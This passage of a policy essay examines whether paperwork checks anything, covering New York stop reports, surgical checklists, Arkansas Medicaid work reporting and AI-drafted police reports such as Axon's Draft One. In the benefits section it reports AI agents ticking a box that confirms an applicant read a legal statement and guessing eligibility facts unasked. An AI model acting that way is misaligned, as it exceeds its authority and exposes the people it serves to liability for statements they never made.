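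A health system could easily test this directly by repeating the antibiotic prompt with three randomised versions: an empty box, a box that the AI has already filled with a reason, and a filled box that the clinician knows a named colleague will review. If the second version works as well as the first, composing the reasons matters less than its defenders think. If only the third does, the effect comes from knowing that a colleague will read the reason. Police departments are already creating a rougher version of this test by introducing drafting tools on known dates. Mummolo's method requires only such a date and a database of stops that includes some measure of whether each stop was justified. The share of stops in which officers find a weapon would be enough, as it was in New York, provided the department keeps recording stops in which they find nothing.

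## Paperwork that checks little

The New York order of 2013 worked because supervisors began to read what officers wrote. Plenty of official paperwork goes unread, or goes to someone who signs whatever arrives, so it takes up time and restrains nobody. There is a serious argument that this is the normal result, though defenders of forms tend to treat such cases as lapses.

Michael Power made that argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He wrote mainly about Britain, where from the 1980s auditors moved beyond company accounts into hospitals, universities and local councils. An auditor can't watch every operation and couldn't judge a surgeon's work if he did. So he checks the hospital's own system of control: whether it has a procedure for reviewing deaths, whether staff followed it, and whether somebody signed. Managers soon learn what auditors want to see and make sure the files show it.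 Staff may then keep the audited paperwork separate from the real work, or drift towards doing whatever is easiest to document. Power's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to how the procedure reassures outsiders whether or not anyone has learned how good the surgery is. Scandals rarely discredit the method, because people usually respond to a failed audit by asking for more auditing.

Power argues from examples and measures little. His thesis is also hard to test, since a file can be clean because the work was done well or only because the paperwork was. Telling which requires a record of the work that the people under scrutiny didn't write. New York's police are unusual in having several such records, including crime statistics and body-camera video.

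### Reasons from a menu

In 2003 the city settled an earlier lawsuit over street stops, *Daniels v. City of New York*, and agreed to a new stop form that replaced the written narrative with tick boxes. The plaintiffs and the city together chose the main reasons listed on the form, picking ones that would survive a challenge in court. An awkward side effect was that officers who had to justify a stop now had a list of acceptable justifications in front of them.

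*Following the Script* (Fagan and Geller, 2015) analysed about 4.5 million of these forms from 2004 to 2012. Over that period, the number of boxes officers ticked per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8, and the share of stops they attributed to evasive or "furtive" behaviour rose from about 40 percent to over 60 percent. They used the "other" boxes, which required a handwritten entry, less often. Fagan and Geller conclude that officers had developed shared scripts that they could apply to almost any stop. Commanders were pressing for more stops while crime was falling, so officers kept needing reasons to stop people.

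Fagan and Geller acknowledge that rising numbers of ticks could also reflect better training. Their comparison with crime statistics is stronger evidence. They sorted the city's precincts into fifths by reported crime and found that officers in the safest fifth ticked "area has high incidence of reported offense" about as often as officers in the most dangerous fifth. Analysis of much smaller areas gave similar results, so small pockets of crime inside quiet precincts don't explain the pattern.

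Fagan and Geller also modeled the number of stops each precinct made from its crime, population and number of officers, and then added the reasons officers gave for the stops. If the reasons described particular suspects, they should have helped to explain the differences between precincts. For five of seven types of suspected crime, the model's explanatory power rose by ten percentage points or less. It rose much more for drug stops, but largely because officers ticked "drug transaction" when they suspected a drug transaction.

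The model is less persuasive than the precinct comparison, because precinct totals could hide good reasons for individual stops. Fagan was also an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Floyd*. The data are ticked boxes, so they are little evidence of what officers write in their own words, as today's form requires.

### The stops nobody wrote down

A scripted report at least records a stop, but other stops go unreported, and the court monitor's team looked for these by watching video. New York law sorts police encounters into levels. At Level 1, an officer asks for information and needs no suspicion of crime. At Level 2, the officer suspects a crime and may ask accusatory questions, but the person can walk away. Level 3 is a Terry stop, which requires a stop report. Denerstein (2024), in *Underreporting of Terry Stops by the NYPD*, explains that the team reviewed 225 videos a quarter, chose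 many that officers had labelled Level 2, and decided which ones showed a stop.

Of the 125 stops the team found in 2023, 59 percent had a report, down from 69 percent in 2022. Officers nearly always filed a report when they had labelled the encounter Level 3, but they filed one in only 9 of the 52 encounters that they had labelled Level 2 and the team considered stops. Some officers may have thought the person was free to go, while others may have chosen the label to avoid the form.

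Because of the way the team chose its videos, 59 percent is not an estimate for the whole city. The audit also leaves out every stop for which the officer never switched on her camera. But the department's lawyers agreed with 93 percent of the team's findings that a stop had occurred.

Of the stops officers reported in the third quarter of 2025, 94 percent were lawful, but the share for all stops, including unreported ones, was probably lower. Specialised units that mostly make stops on their own initiative filed fewer reports than ordinary patrol officers, and stops of that kind are more often unlawful.

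The supervisor's review is supposed to catch the bad stops that do get reported. Denerstein (2026), in *Monitor's Thirtieth Report*, compares the supervisors' verdicts for that quarter with those of three other reviewers:

| Reviewer | Stops judged unlawful | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's supervisor | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Command's self-inspection | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Department's audit section | 6% | 15% | 18% |
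| Court monitor | 6% | 18% | 27% |

The reviewers did not all work from the same sample, so the small differences between them mean little. But the supervisors' judgments differ clearly even from those of inspectors in their own commands, so ignorance of the law is an unlikely explanation. A sergeant who marks a search as unlawful has to do something about an officer he will work with the next day. Whatever the cause, supervisors passed nearly every report, so their signatures are almost no help in judging whether a search was lawful.

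New York responded to missing paperwork by requiring more of it. The City Council passed the How Many Stops Act over the mayor's veto in January 2024, and since that July officers have also had to log Level 1 and Level 2 encounters. Each entry takes about thirty seconds. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* counts 2.7 million encounters from July 2024 to June 2025, nearly 98 percent of them Level 1. The older public data covered only Terry stops, about one percent of the total. Relative to their share of the population, Black New Yorkers were nearly three times as likely as white New Yorkers to face a Level 1 encounter, eleven times as likely to face a Terry stop and nearly eighteen times as likely to face a Level 2 encounter. Officers initiated 91 percent of the Level 2 encounters.

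The institute belongs to the Legal Defense Fund, which campaigned for the law. Its figures depend on officers choosing the right level, and the monitor's videos show that they often choose the wrong one. The entries are also too short to make an officer reconsider. But at thirty seconds each, 2.7 million entries take only about 22,500 hours, roughly what a dozen officers work in a year, and they give the public totals that nobody had before.

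The Act may also have weakened the incentive to mislabel stops, since a Level 2 label no longer avoids all the paperwork. The monitor found no report for 47 percent of stops in the third quarter of 2024 and for 29 percent (10 of 35) a year later. But the later sample is small, and the department had started new compliance meetings in the same year, so the Act's share of the improvement is unknown.

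### The checklist that worked until it was compulsory

The best-known claim that a short form saves lives comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports on eight hospitals around the world that introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team pauses three times to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether antibiotics have been given. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

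Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt a surgical safety checklist and made them publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

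Part of the gap may come from the first study's lack of comparison hospitals, which means that other changes could have caused some of the improvement it attributed to the checklist. Ontario's patients were also at much lower risk to begin with, and three months is a short time to change habits. The Ontario result doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, since its margin of error runs from a 20 percent cut in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. A later trial supports the checklist. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent.

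Power's readers will suspect that a ministry can make surgical teams tick the boxes on a checklist but can't make them discuss the items. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but Urbach and colleagues used administrative records and did not observe any operations, so their study can't show how many teams ticked the boxes without discussing the items.

### Forms that the public must fill in

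When a form that officials fill in checks little, it mainly wastes time and creates a false sense of security. A form that the state requires from the public can do direct harm. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning costs (finding out that a programme exists and what it demands), compliance costs (forms, documents, waiting) and psychological costs (such as stress and stigma). They argue that these burdens are often political choices, as when legislators who lack the votes to cut a benefit make it hard to get.

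In June 2018 Arkansas, which had already let an algorithm set disabled people's home-care hours, introduced a work-reporting rule for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It became the first state to remove people from Medicaid for not reporting work. Enrollees aged 30 to 49 had to work or do other approved activities for about 20 hours a week and report it every month, at first only through a website. Anyone who missed three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the time a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

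For *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019), Sommers, Goldman and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and in comparison states. Citing their results, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the uninsured share of the targeted age group rose from 10.5 percent in 2016 to 14.5 percent in 2018, while employment did not change significantly. Sommers told the American Hospital Association that people usually lost coverage because the process confused them or because they had never heard of the rule. In *Déjà vu*, a commentary for an advocacy group, Wikle estimates that 97 percent of the people subject to the policy either met the requirement or should have been exempt. The share was presumably lower among those who lost coverage.

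Arkansas officials said this was not a robust evaluation. Alex Azar, then the US health secretary, pointed out that only 1,452 of the 18,000 had reapplied, and took this as a sign that the rest had found jobs with insurance, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some people must have had other insurance, because the share of the age group with Medicaid or subsidised private cover fell from 70.5 to 63.7 percent, more than the uninsured share rose, according to MMIT's *Did Arkansas' Medicaid Work Requirements Boost Employment?*. But people who don't know why they lost their coverage may not reapply either.

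Later research has mostly contradicted him. *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) used a separate national survey and estimated that uninsurance rose by 4.4 percentage points, with no significant change in employment or employer coverage. Over 55 percent of those who lost coverage had put off care because of the cost, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, still defends the policy, arguing that work requirements could make Medicaid more affordable and direct it to the most vulnerable patients. Similar rules are due to start nationwide in 2027.

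Since Nichols and Zeckhauser in 1982, economists have defended such hurdles more generally by arguing that a tedious application can discourage people who don't much need the benefit. But a hurdle can only sort people this way if they know it exists, and in Arkansas many did not.

### The same friction on both sides of the counter

A stop report and a log of working hours look much alike, but they differ in who bears the consequences when the form is missing. If an officer files no stop report, the stop has still happened, and perhaps only an auditor with the video will ever know. If a claimant doesn't file her hours, she loses her insurance. Paperwork that discourages officials from using power over people can be worthwhile even when it is clumsy. When people must do the same work to claim something they are entitled to, it keeps them from getting it, especially those with the least time,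 literacy or internet access.

The two kinds of form are sometimes hard to separate. A caseworker who has to prove to auditors that she checked an applicant's income will ask the applicant for payslips, so the audit requirement creates paperwork for the applicant too. Agencies could often avoid this by using records the state already holds.

For claimants, then, software that removes the effort is mostly good news. An AI agent could read a letter from the Medicaid office, explain it, fill in the hours from payslips every month and keep proof that it had filed them. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes an informal test from April 2026. Propel, which makes an app for people on food stamps (officially SNAP), asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to fill in applications in California and Florida for an invented applicant. Both agents found the right website and programme,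 and Claude pointed out that the applicant's bank statement didn't match the balance on the form. But both guessed at facts that affect eligibility, cut a phone number with too many digits to ten without asking, and ticked a box confirming that the applicant had read a legal statement.

The clumsier errors will probably disappear as agents improve, but the ticked box is a design choice. It creates the same problem as the sergeant's signature, because the agency gets a declaration from someone who never considered it. It is also more dangerous for the applicant, who may have to answer for a false statement on a benefits claim. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* proposes that agents prepare applications but never sign them or accept legal terms unless the user has seen the full text, and that the user review every answer that affects eligibility. It also recommends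 marking applications as AI-assisted so that agencies can track what happens to them.

Propel has a commercial interest in such agents, but it also describes a failure that explains the caution. In 2015 Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, began faxing food-stamp applications to states on its customers' behalf, naming itself as their authorised representative. Some arrived containing only symbols, and Intuit shut the service down by the end of January. Agents could cause the same trouble on a larger scale. A legislature that relied on tedium to keep enrolment down might also respond by requiring steps that software can't complete, such as in-person interviews.

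### Reports that the state demands of itself

Legislatures also impose paperwork on their own agencies. Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, used an AI tool to search 500 million words of state law and found about 47,000 reporting requirements. California's requirements grew roughly 400 percent between 2000 and 2025. About 30 percent of its recurring reports may never have been filed, although the state's tracking database could be missing some that agencies completed. Maryland's agencies filed 1,503 reports in fiscal year 2023, and reading them all would take between 3.5 and 14 weeks of full-time work, while the legislature sits for 13 weeks.

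Unread reports can be wrong for a long time. A San Francisco housing report overstated evictions by about 1,600 units, or 40 percent, and nobody noticed. Ho and colleagues also quote David Chiu, a former legislator, who said reporting duties pile up because members sometimes demand a report when they lack the votes for a law.

California's strategic plan for information technology takes 3,500 staff hours and costs over $870,000 a year, and people downloaded it more than 31,000 times in eight months. A report on jet fuel costs about $2,250 a quarter and gets five downloads a year. Neither cost nor downloads are enough to judge whether a report is worth writing, since one of the jet fuel report's few readers could be an auditor who acts on it.

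So the useful work is sorting the requirements worth keeping from the rest, and AI has made that much easier. An earlier search by the same group led San Francisco to streamline more than a third of its reporting requirements, according to Stanford's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape*. The group's model statute would make new requirements expire unless legislators renewed them, and would track each report's costs and benefits.

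### Telling a working checkpoint from an empty one

Asking the people who run a checkpoint whether it works is unlikely to help, because they will usually offer the completed paperwork as proof. Counting refusals is a better start. A reviewer who never sends anything back is either seeing excellent work, perhaps because officials fear the check and keep bad cases away from it, or not looking. To tell which, someone independent has to review a sample again, as New York's monitor did.

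An agency can also check whether the entries change when the facts do. It can test any tick box for which it has outside data, as Fagan and Geller did with "high crime area", and software could run that comparison on every form. To find missing forms, an agency has to start from the video, as the monitor did, and look for the paperwork that should go with it.

Managers can test a form more directly by submitting a deliberately unjustified case. If it gets signed off, they learn more than they would from inspecting signatures. They can also suspend the form in randomly chosen offices for a few months and see what changes besides the workload. The antibiotic prompts would have passed this second test, since prescribing crept back up when they ended. A check against rare disasters could fail it and still be worth keeping, because a few months may not include a single case that the check would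 have stopped.

Arkansas's work reports would have done well on several of these tests. They led to thousands of refusals, and coverage partly recovered, to 66.1 percent, after the judge halted them. But a checkpoint can change many outcomes and still stop the wrong people, so the reviewers who redo a sample also have to check how many of the people it turned away had met the rule.

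## AI-drafted police reports

A page of prose about a single arrest is much harder for an auditor to check than a tick box, which can be compared with crime statistics, and the prose matters far more to the person arrested. Since 2024, American police departments have been buying software that drafts this prose. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Hundreds of US departments use it (Fradella and White 2026, *AI is writing police reports*).

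### What the report is for

When police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge usually has to decide within 48 hours whether they had probable cause, meaning enough facts for a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. The judge can decide this from the police report, without questioning the officer. The prosecutor, who was not at the scene either, reads the same report to choose the charges, and the defence lawyer reads it to tell the client how strong the case looks.

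Most cases end before anyone tests the police report. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court said that guilty pleas made up 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state convictions. Fradella and White, who study criminal justice at Arizona State University, point out that the report is therefore often the main account used to resolve a case. A mistake in it can affect what someone pleads guilty to, even if the officer never has to defend the report in court.

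If there is a trial, the officer normally testifies before the jury, often a year or more after the arrest, and rereads her report to prepare. The defence lawyer compares her testimony with the report. Suppose she testifies that the man reached for his waistband, but the report doesn't mention it. The lawyer will ask why she left out something so important. The question is strong because she chose the report's words herself while her memory was fresh. If software wrote the first draft, she can answer that the software left it out and she didn't notice. That may be true, and the lawyer can do little to challenge it unless somebody kept the draft.

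The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argues in The Conversation's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that because the legal system depends so heavily on police reports, it must ensure that police use AI justly as well as openly when drafting them. He wants more states to regulate the practice, but doubts that regulation will be enough unless courts and defence lawyers also examine the tools critically.

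### From the camera to the signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes the process. When an officer stops recording, her camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can ask for a draft. She selects one or more recordings, then enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether she made an arrest. She also chooses a length, from around 200 words to 600–800.

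The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found in 2025 that a variant of ChatGPT wrote the draft from the dialogue and did not process the video. A clenched fist or a knife on a table appears in the draft only if somebody mentions it.

Axon advises officers who use its report-drafting tool to talk more, describing aloud what they see and decide, repeating what people tell them, and translating foreign speech into English, the only language the tool supports. This changes the recording as well as the report. An officer who says "he's reaching for something" has given her account before anyone knows how the encounter will end, which makes it good evidence of what she believed. But if she knows her commentary will become the report, she can also choose her words with the report in mind. Axon recommends repeating people's words partly because "your body camera always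 hears your words best", so the transcript is likely to be clearer for the officer's speech than for the suspect's.

Before drafting, the software can also ask the officer for details that seem to be missing from the transcript, which she types or speaks. If the agency allows it, she can skip the recording and have the software write from her own account alone. The evidence on forms supports a similar order, in which the official gives her reasons before the machine writes anything. But Axon tells officers to treat these notes as "an informal memo for your eyes only", and the system does not store them, logging only that she provided some.

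When the draft appears, the officer can lengthen it, shorten it, discard it, or insert it into her report and start editing. Where the audio lacked a necessary fact, the draft contains an [INSERT] placeholder. She can't submit the report until she fills in each placeholder or, as EFF notes, deletes it.

Finally, the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail, that it accurately represents her recollection, and that she is willing to testify to its accuracy. Agencies can change the statement's wording. In Axon's own records system, the report then goes to a supervisor. Officers whose agencies use another company's system copy the text across, and they can copy passages of up to 250 characters, totaling as much as half the draft, before the software requires a signature.

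### Safeguards that each agency chooses

Axon lets agencies turn on several checks against careless approval. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as a claim that an international spy network turned out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't copy or submit the text until she removes these sentences. Another requires her to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the words, although an agency can make this only a warning.

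An officer can easily satisfy the minimum-change rule without checking the draft. Deleting or moving words counts as a change, so an officer could pass a 10 percent threshold by moving a paragraph. Filling in the placeholders also counts, though removing the planted absurdities sensibly does not. No threshold can distinguish a correction from a cosmetic edit, and the rule requires officers to alter even accurate drafts.

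Agencies can also block drafting for certain incidents. They can choose from twelve types, including domestic disputes, sexual offences and impaired driving, as well as each level of charge. By default, the software does not draft reports on felonies or arrests, though an agency can turn this restriction off. It is probably the most valuable safeguard, because someone's liberty depends on those reports.

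An officer can also get around a block by describing the incident differently. This is the same evasion as choosing another diagnosis to avoid the antibiotic prompt, or labelling a stop Level 2 to avoid the stop report. Axon anticipated this, and the log records the incident type, charge level and arrest status at each request. Someone who reviews the log can therefore see that the software blocked a draft and that the officer then changed her answers, but the evidence is useful only if someone does review it.

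When an administrator creates a new role, people in it can by default read transcripts and generate drafts, but they can't watch the video until somebody grants permission. If an agency overlooks this setting, officers could approve drafts they can't check against the footage.

### Who wrote which sentence

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of Axon's Draft One, based on police records and the company's manuals and marketing. It found that the software did not save the first draft or any later version. Once an officer had copied the text and closed the window, nothing showed which parts the software had written, so a reader couldn't tell whether a false statement came from the officer or the software.

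At a roundtable, someone asked Axon's senior product manager for generative AI whether anyone could later see what the AI had suggested. He replied that the company did not store the original draft, "and that's by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. A colleague added that officers using a word processor don't have to save every draft either.

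The comparison between a discarded AI draft and the sentences an officer crosses out has some force, because defence lawyers never received those sentences either. But the officer wrote those sentences herself. EFF replied that an AI-assisted report combines the work of two parties, and that only the first draft shows which statements the officer adopted from the software. EFF opposes AI-written police reports altogether, and its claim that Axon meant to frustrate audits goes slightly beyond the evidence, but not far, because Axon discards the drafts to spare its customers from disclosing them.

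Counting the reports was difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't list their Draft One reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office could, because it required a disclosure at the end of each one, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 written over about four months. Axon tracked which reports used the tool, and exported the data for one Colorado department that was struggling to answer a records request.

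Some of this has changed. Agencies can now generate a usage report covering all their officers. Since December 2025 they have also been able to keep the original draft, but the setting is off by default, and Axon offers it only in the United States. Axon explains the default as a way to avoid storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. A department using Draft One now has the following material available for a later check:

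| Material | What remains |
|---|---|
| Body-camera recording | Kept under the agency's rules for evidence |
| What the officer typed or said to the drafting tool | Nothing, except a log entry that she provided something |
| First draft | Kept only if the agency switches retention on |
| Versions during editing | Nothing |
| Request, incident details and typed acknowledgement | Logged |
| Final report | Kept in the agency's records system |

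Losing the edited versions matters least, because anyone who has the first draft and the final report can compare them and see what changed, though not in what order. Losing the officer's notes is more serious. If the first draft contains a statement that isn't on the recording, either the officer supplied it or the software made it up, and no one can tell which from the surviving records. Even if an agency retains a draft, Axon's records system deletes the whole draft when the agency redacts the narrative to seal part of a case, unless someone downloaded it first.

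Departments could easily make up for the missing notes without changing the software. Axon suggests that officers narrate at certain moments, including the end of a call, while the camera is still running. That narration is part of the recording, so the agency keeps it as evidence. If a department required a short spoken account on camera before anyone generated a draft, it would have the officer's own version.

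### What the laws require

California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police to disclose when they used AI to write all or part of an official report and to name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that she reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the AI used. The law also limits what vendors may do with the information police give them.

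While SB 524 was still a bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, couldn't comply. Axon introduced draft retention weeks before the law took effect, and its guide describes the feature as a response to new legislation. One state's law therefore gave every American department an option that Axon had earlier presented as undesirable. Departments in other states can leave it off unless their own state requires it.

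Utah's law, passed in 2025, requires less than California's. Agencies must have a policy on generative AI, a report written with it must carry a disclaimer, and the author must certify that she has checked it for accuracy. A defence lawyer can therefore learn that software helped to write a report, but Utah, unlike California, does not require agencies to keep the draft that would show what the software wrote.

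Neither law restricts AI drafting to minor incidents or sets a standard of accuracy. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief for prosecutors, argues that nobody outside the companies can judge how reliable these tools are without independent validation and published test results. Researchers could run such tests on the first drafts that California now requires agencies to keep, comparing each draft with its recording and the report the officer signed.

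Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026) that companies selling several police products have an interest in how reports describe those products. Axon makes both report-drafting software and the Taser, so a report on a Taser that failed or injured someone could embarrass the company whose software drafts it. Stanley offers no case in which a vendor acted on this incentive. With enough retained drafts, researchers could check whether descriptions of the vendor's products match the recordings.

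### Whether it saves time

Police buy these tools mainly to save time, and Axon has claimed that Draft One halves the time officers spend writing. Ian Adams and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2024, of 85 patrol officers and 755 reports in a medium-sized department. Fradella and White note that officers spent nearly an hour on each report. AI assistance made no significant difference to how long a report took. A further comparison of about 6,000 reports from a whole year gave the same result.

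Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that Anchorage's police tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The deputy chief said the department had hoped to save significant time, but officers spent the time they saved reviewing the drafts.

Other departments are enthusiastic. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) describes pilots from California to Hawaii that save hours of paperwork, though EFF acknowledges that results vary, even between officers in the same department. These accounts are weaker evidence than the trial because enthusiastic departments choose both the tool and the figures they publicise. But the trial tested an early version in one department, and a new one might find something different. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and Axon now asks officers for missing facts before drafting, which should reduce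 the rewriting.

A large time saving isn't always good for oversight. When a tool saves no time, one possible reason is that officers are typing less but checking more, as they promise to do when they sign a report. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10 percent of the narrative themselves. A department that judges the tool by hours saved would prefer Warren's result to Anchorage's, but it can't tell from the hours whether officers in Warren read the drafts carefully. It could find out by comparing a sample of approved reports with the footage.

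### Absurd errors and plausible ones

In December 2025 an AI-drafted police report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog. The camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The department was testing Draft One and a rival product, Code Four, and the local television station attributed the report to Draft One. Sergeant Rick Keel said the incident taught the department "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports".

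The story spread widely, but SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post, is right that this is the safest kind of mistake, because no sergeant would approve it. Its example of a dangerous mistake is a report that says a man "reached into" his waistband when he had "reached toward" it. The wrong wording suggests a weapon and might justify a search or a shooting.

In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported an example of this from a test in that country. According to Fradella and White, Draft One worked from the recording of a past case and wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the footage, the woman said there had been "no threats or anything like that". An officer caught the error by going back to the recording. Someone checking only whether the draft made sense would have missed it, and in a real case the sentence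 could have affected the charge or the bail decision.

This exposes a weakness in Axon's planted errors. A sentence about spying squirrels tests only whether the officer has read the page, while the mistakes that harm people look like ordinary police prose. Planting plausible errors, such as the wrong colour of car, would be a better test. The software could track each planted error, block the report until it was gone, and record whether the officer found it unaided. But safeguards can fail. According to EFF, Axon told one department about a bug that had let officers bypass them on at least three occasions. A plausible false detail that slipped through would become part of the evidence, which is worse than the embarrassment of a stray squirrel. Agencies could avoid this risk by running the test on copies of closed cases.

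Officers also make mistakes in reports they write without AI, and few departments measure how often. A draft based on a recording is probably more accurate than an officer's memory about who said what, and less accurate about anything that happened silently. A fair test would compare AI drafts that officers have edited with reports that officers wrote alone, checking both against the video. Departments with body cameras could already run this test.

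### Whether a draft can change the memory

In Axon's acknowledgement, the officer confirms that the report matches her recollection. This is a weak check if reading the draft can alter that recollection. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that wording can change what people remember. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed 150 students a film of a car crash and asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others when they "hit" each other. A week later, 32 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second remembered seeing broken glass, though there was none in the film.

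A fluent AI draft that gets a detail wrong might alter an officer's memory in the same way. She has an advantage over the students, who only watched a film, because she was at the scene and took part in what happened. But her training doesn't obviously protect her from this effect.

If the effect does carry over to police work, it is worse than ordinary carelessness. An officer who skims a draft and misses an error may still notice it before the trial because she remembers what happened, but if she has come to remember the error as fact, she will think the report is right every time she rereads it. Cross-examination might not expose the error either, since it is good at exposing witnesses who are lying or unsure, and she would be sincere and confident.

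Here too, the best protection is for the officer to give her own account before she sees the draft, so that someone can later compare it with the draft and with her testimony. Body cameras already created some of the same problem, since an officer who watches the video before writing may report what the camera recorded as if she had seen it herself. But the video at least shows what happened, while a draft is an interpretation of it that is sometimes wrong.

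### Prosecutors and judges respond

The King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle took the strictest position, telling police in September 2024 that it would not accept narratives written with the help of AI. Fair and Just Prosecution calls it the first prosecutor's office in the country to announce such a policy publicly. In the memo, which GeekWire published, the office sympathised with short-staffed departments and acknowledged that AI is already part of many everyday products, but raised concerns about the privacy of police data. A spokesman, Casey McNerthney, told FOX 13 Seattle (*Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*) that the office did not want a simple, unintended error to spoil good police work.

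A ban is clear and keeps the officer's own words in the report, but it is hard to enforce because AI text looks like any other text. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) covers a complaint that a Seattle police sergeant had used ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools to help write internal reports. The sergeant admitted using AI but denied entering sensitive information, and the department had no AI policy. These general-purpose tools leave no police audit trail, so if a ban on Draft One pushes officers towards them, supervisors will know less about officers' use of AI than before.

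Other prosecutors have been less strict. Before any state law required it, the Santa Clara County District Attorney in California suggested that police disclose in each report that they had used Draft One. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, advised caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

In one Arizona case, a court released a suspect after the police report disclosed that AI had helped write it. On 29 October 2026 a state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving in Phoenix. According to the report, the man was driving at 100 miles an hour, his breath smelled of alcohol, there were open containers in the car, and he showed all six signs of intoxication that the trooper tested for. The report ended with a note that the officer had generated it "with assistance from Truleo AI", a rival to Draft One, and that it reflected his own observations and recollections.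 WKJC's *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* recounts that Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, said he couldn't weigh allegations that a generative AI might have written. He found no probable cause and released the man. The charges remained, and the case could continue.

Sean Harrington, who directs an AI and law centre at Arizona State University, was unconvinced. In The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026), he points out that no rule forbids officers to draft with AI and that they remain responsible for the facts. The trooper's department also required him to check the draft against the footage and required a supervisor to review it. A microphone can't record the smell of alcohol, so that detail must have come from the trooper, unless the software invented it.

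At a first hearing the commissioner has the paper and little else, and he can't tell from a general assurance that the officer reviewed the report what the trooper noticed and what the software added. With the first draft and the trooper's own notes, he could have separated the two in minutes. But an identical report without the disclosure would presumably have passed, so under his ruling officers who are honest about using AI risk losing cases that less honest colleagues keep. In Draft One the disclosure at the top or bottom of the report is optional, and the officer can delete it, though the log still shows that she used the tool. Disclosure will therefore work only where it is compulsory and someone compares the reports with the logs.

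Fenzel dealt with a second case soon afterwards. Police in Gilbert, near Phoenix, arrested a woman on 12 November after a domestic disturbance, and their report disclosed that they had used Draft One. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that Fenzel rejected the felony charge because the narrative mentioned no specific threats and noted that the woman had not moved towards the alleged victim. He accepted the misdemeanours but gave the evidence less weight because he didn't know how much the AI had contributed. Draft One's default settings block drafts for both arrests and felonies, so either Gilbert's police had changed the settings or the officer had described the incident differently in the menu.

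On 10 November the county's prosecutors had sent police a model disclosure, but admitted they did not know what judges expected. In it, the officer states that she used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that all the facts came from her own investigation. This would poorly describe the use of Draft One, which writes the narrative from a transcript before the officer writes anything, though it might be accurate for an officer who wrote her own narrative and had software tidy it.

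If officers paste the same disclosure into every report, judges will learn as little from it as they did from the phrase "furtive movements" in New York. A more useful disclosure would identify the recordings the software used, state whether the officer gave her own account before seeing the draft, and say where the court can find the first draft.

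## AI-drafted clinical notes

Doctors now also sign text that software has drafted. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's audit office, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for help with notes or billing codes rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. The usual tool for notes is an AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the note. A doctor usually has less reason than a police officer to slant her account, but the patient's next doctor may act on a mistake in the note within hours.

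### What a note is for

A clinical note is a doctor's account of one consultation, or of one day in a patient's hospital stay. Its main purpose is to guide the next clinician. A night doctor who has never met the patient relies on it to learn which drug the day team chose and what would make them change it. An omission can do as much harm as an error, because a doctor who finds no allergy in the note may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

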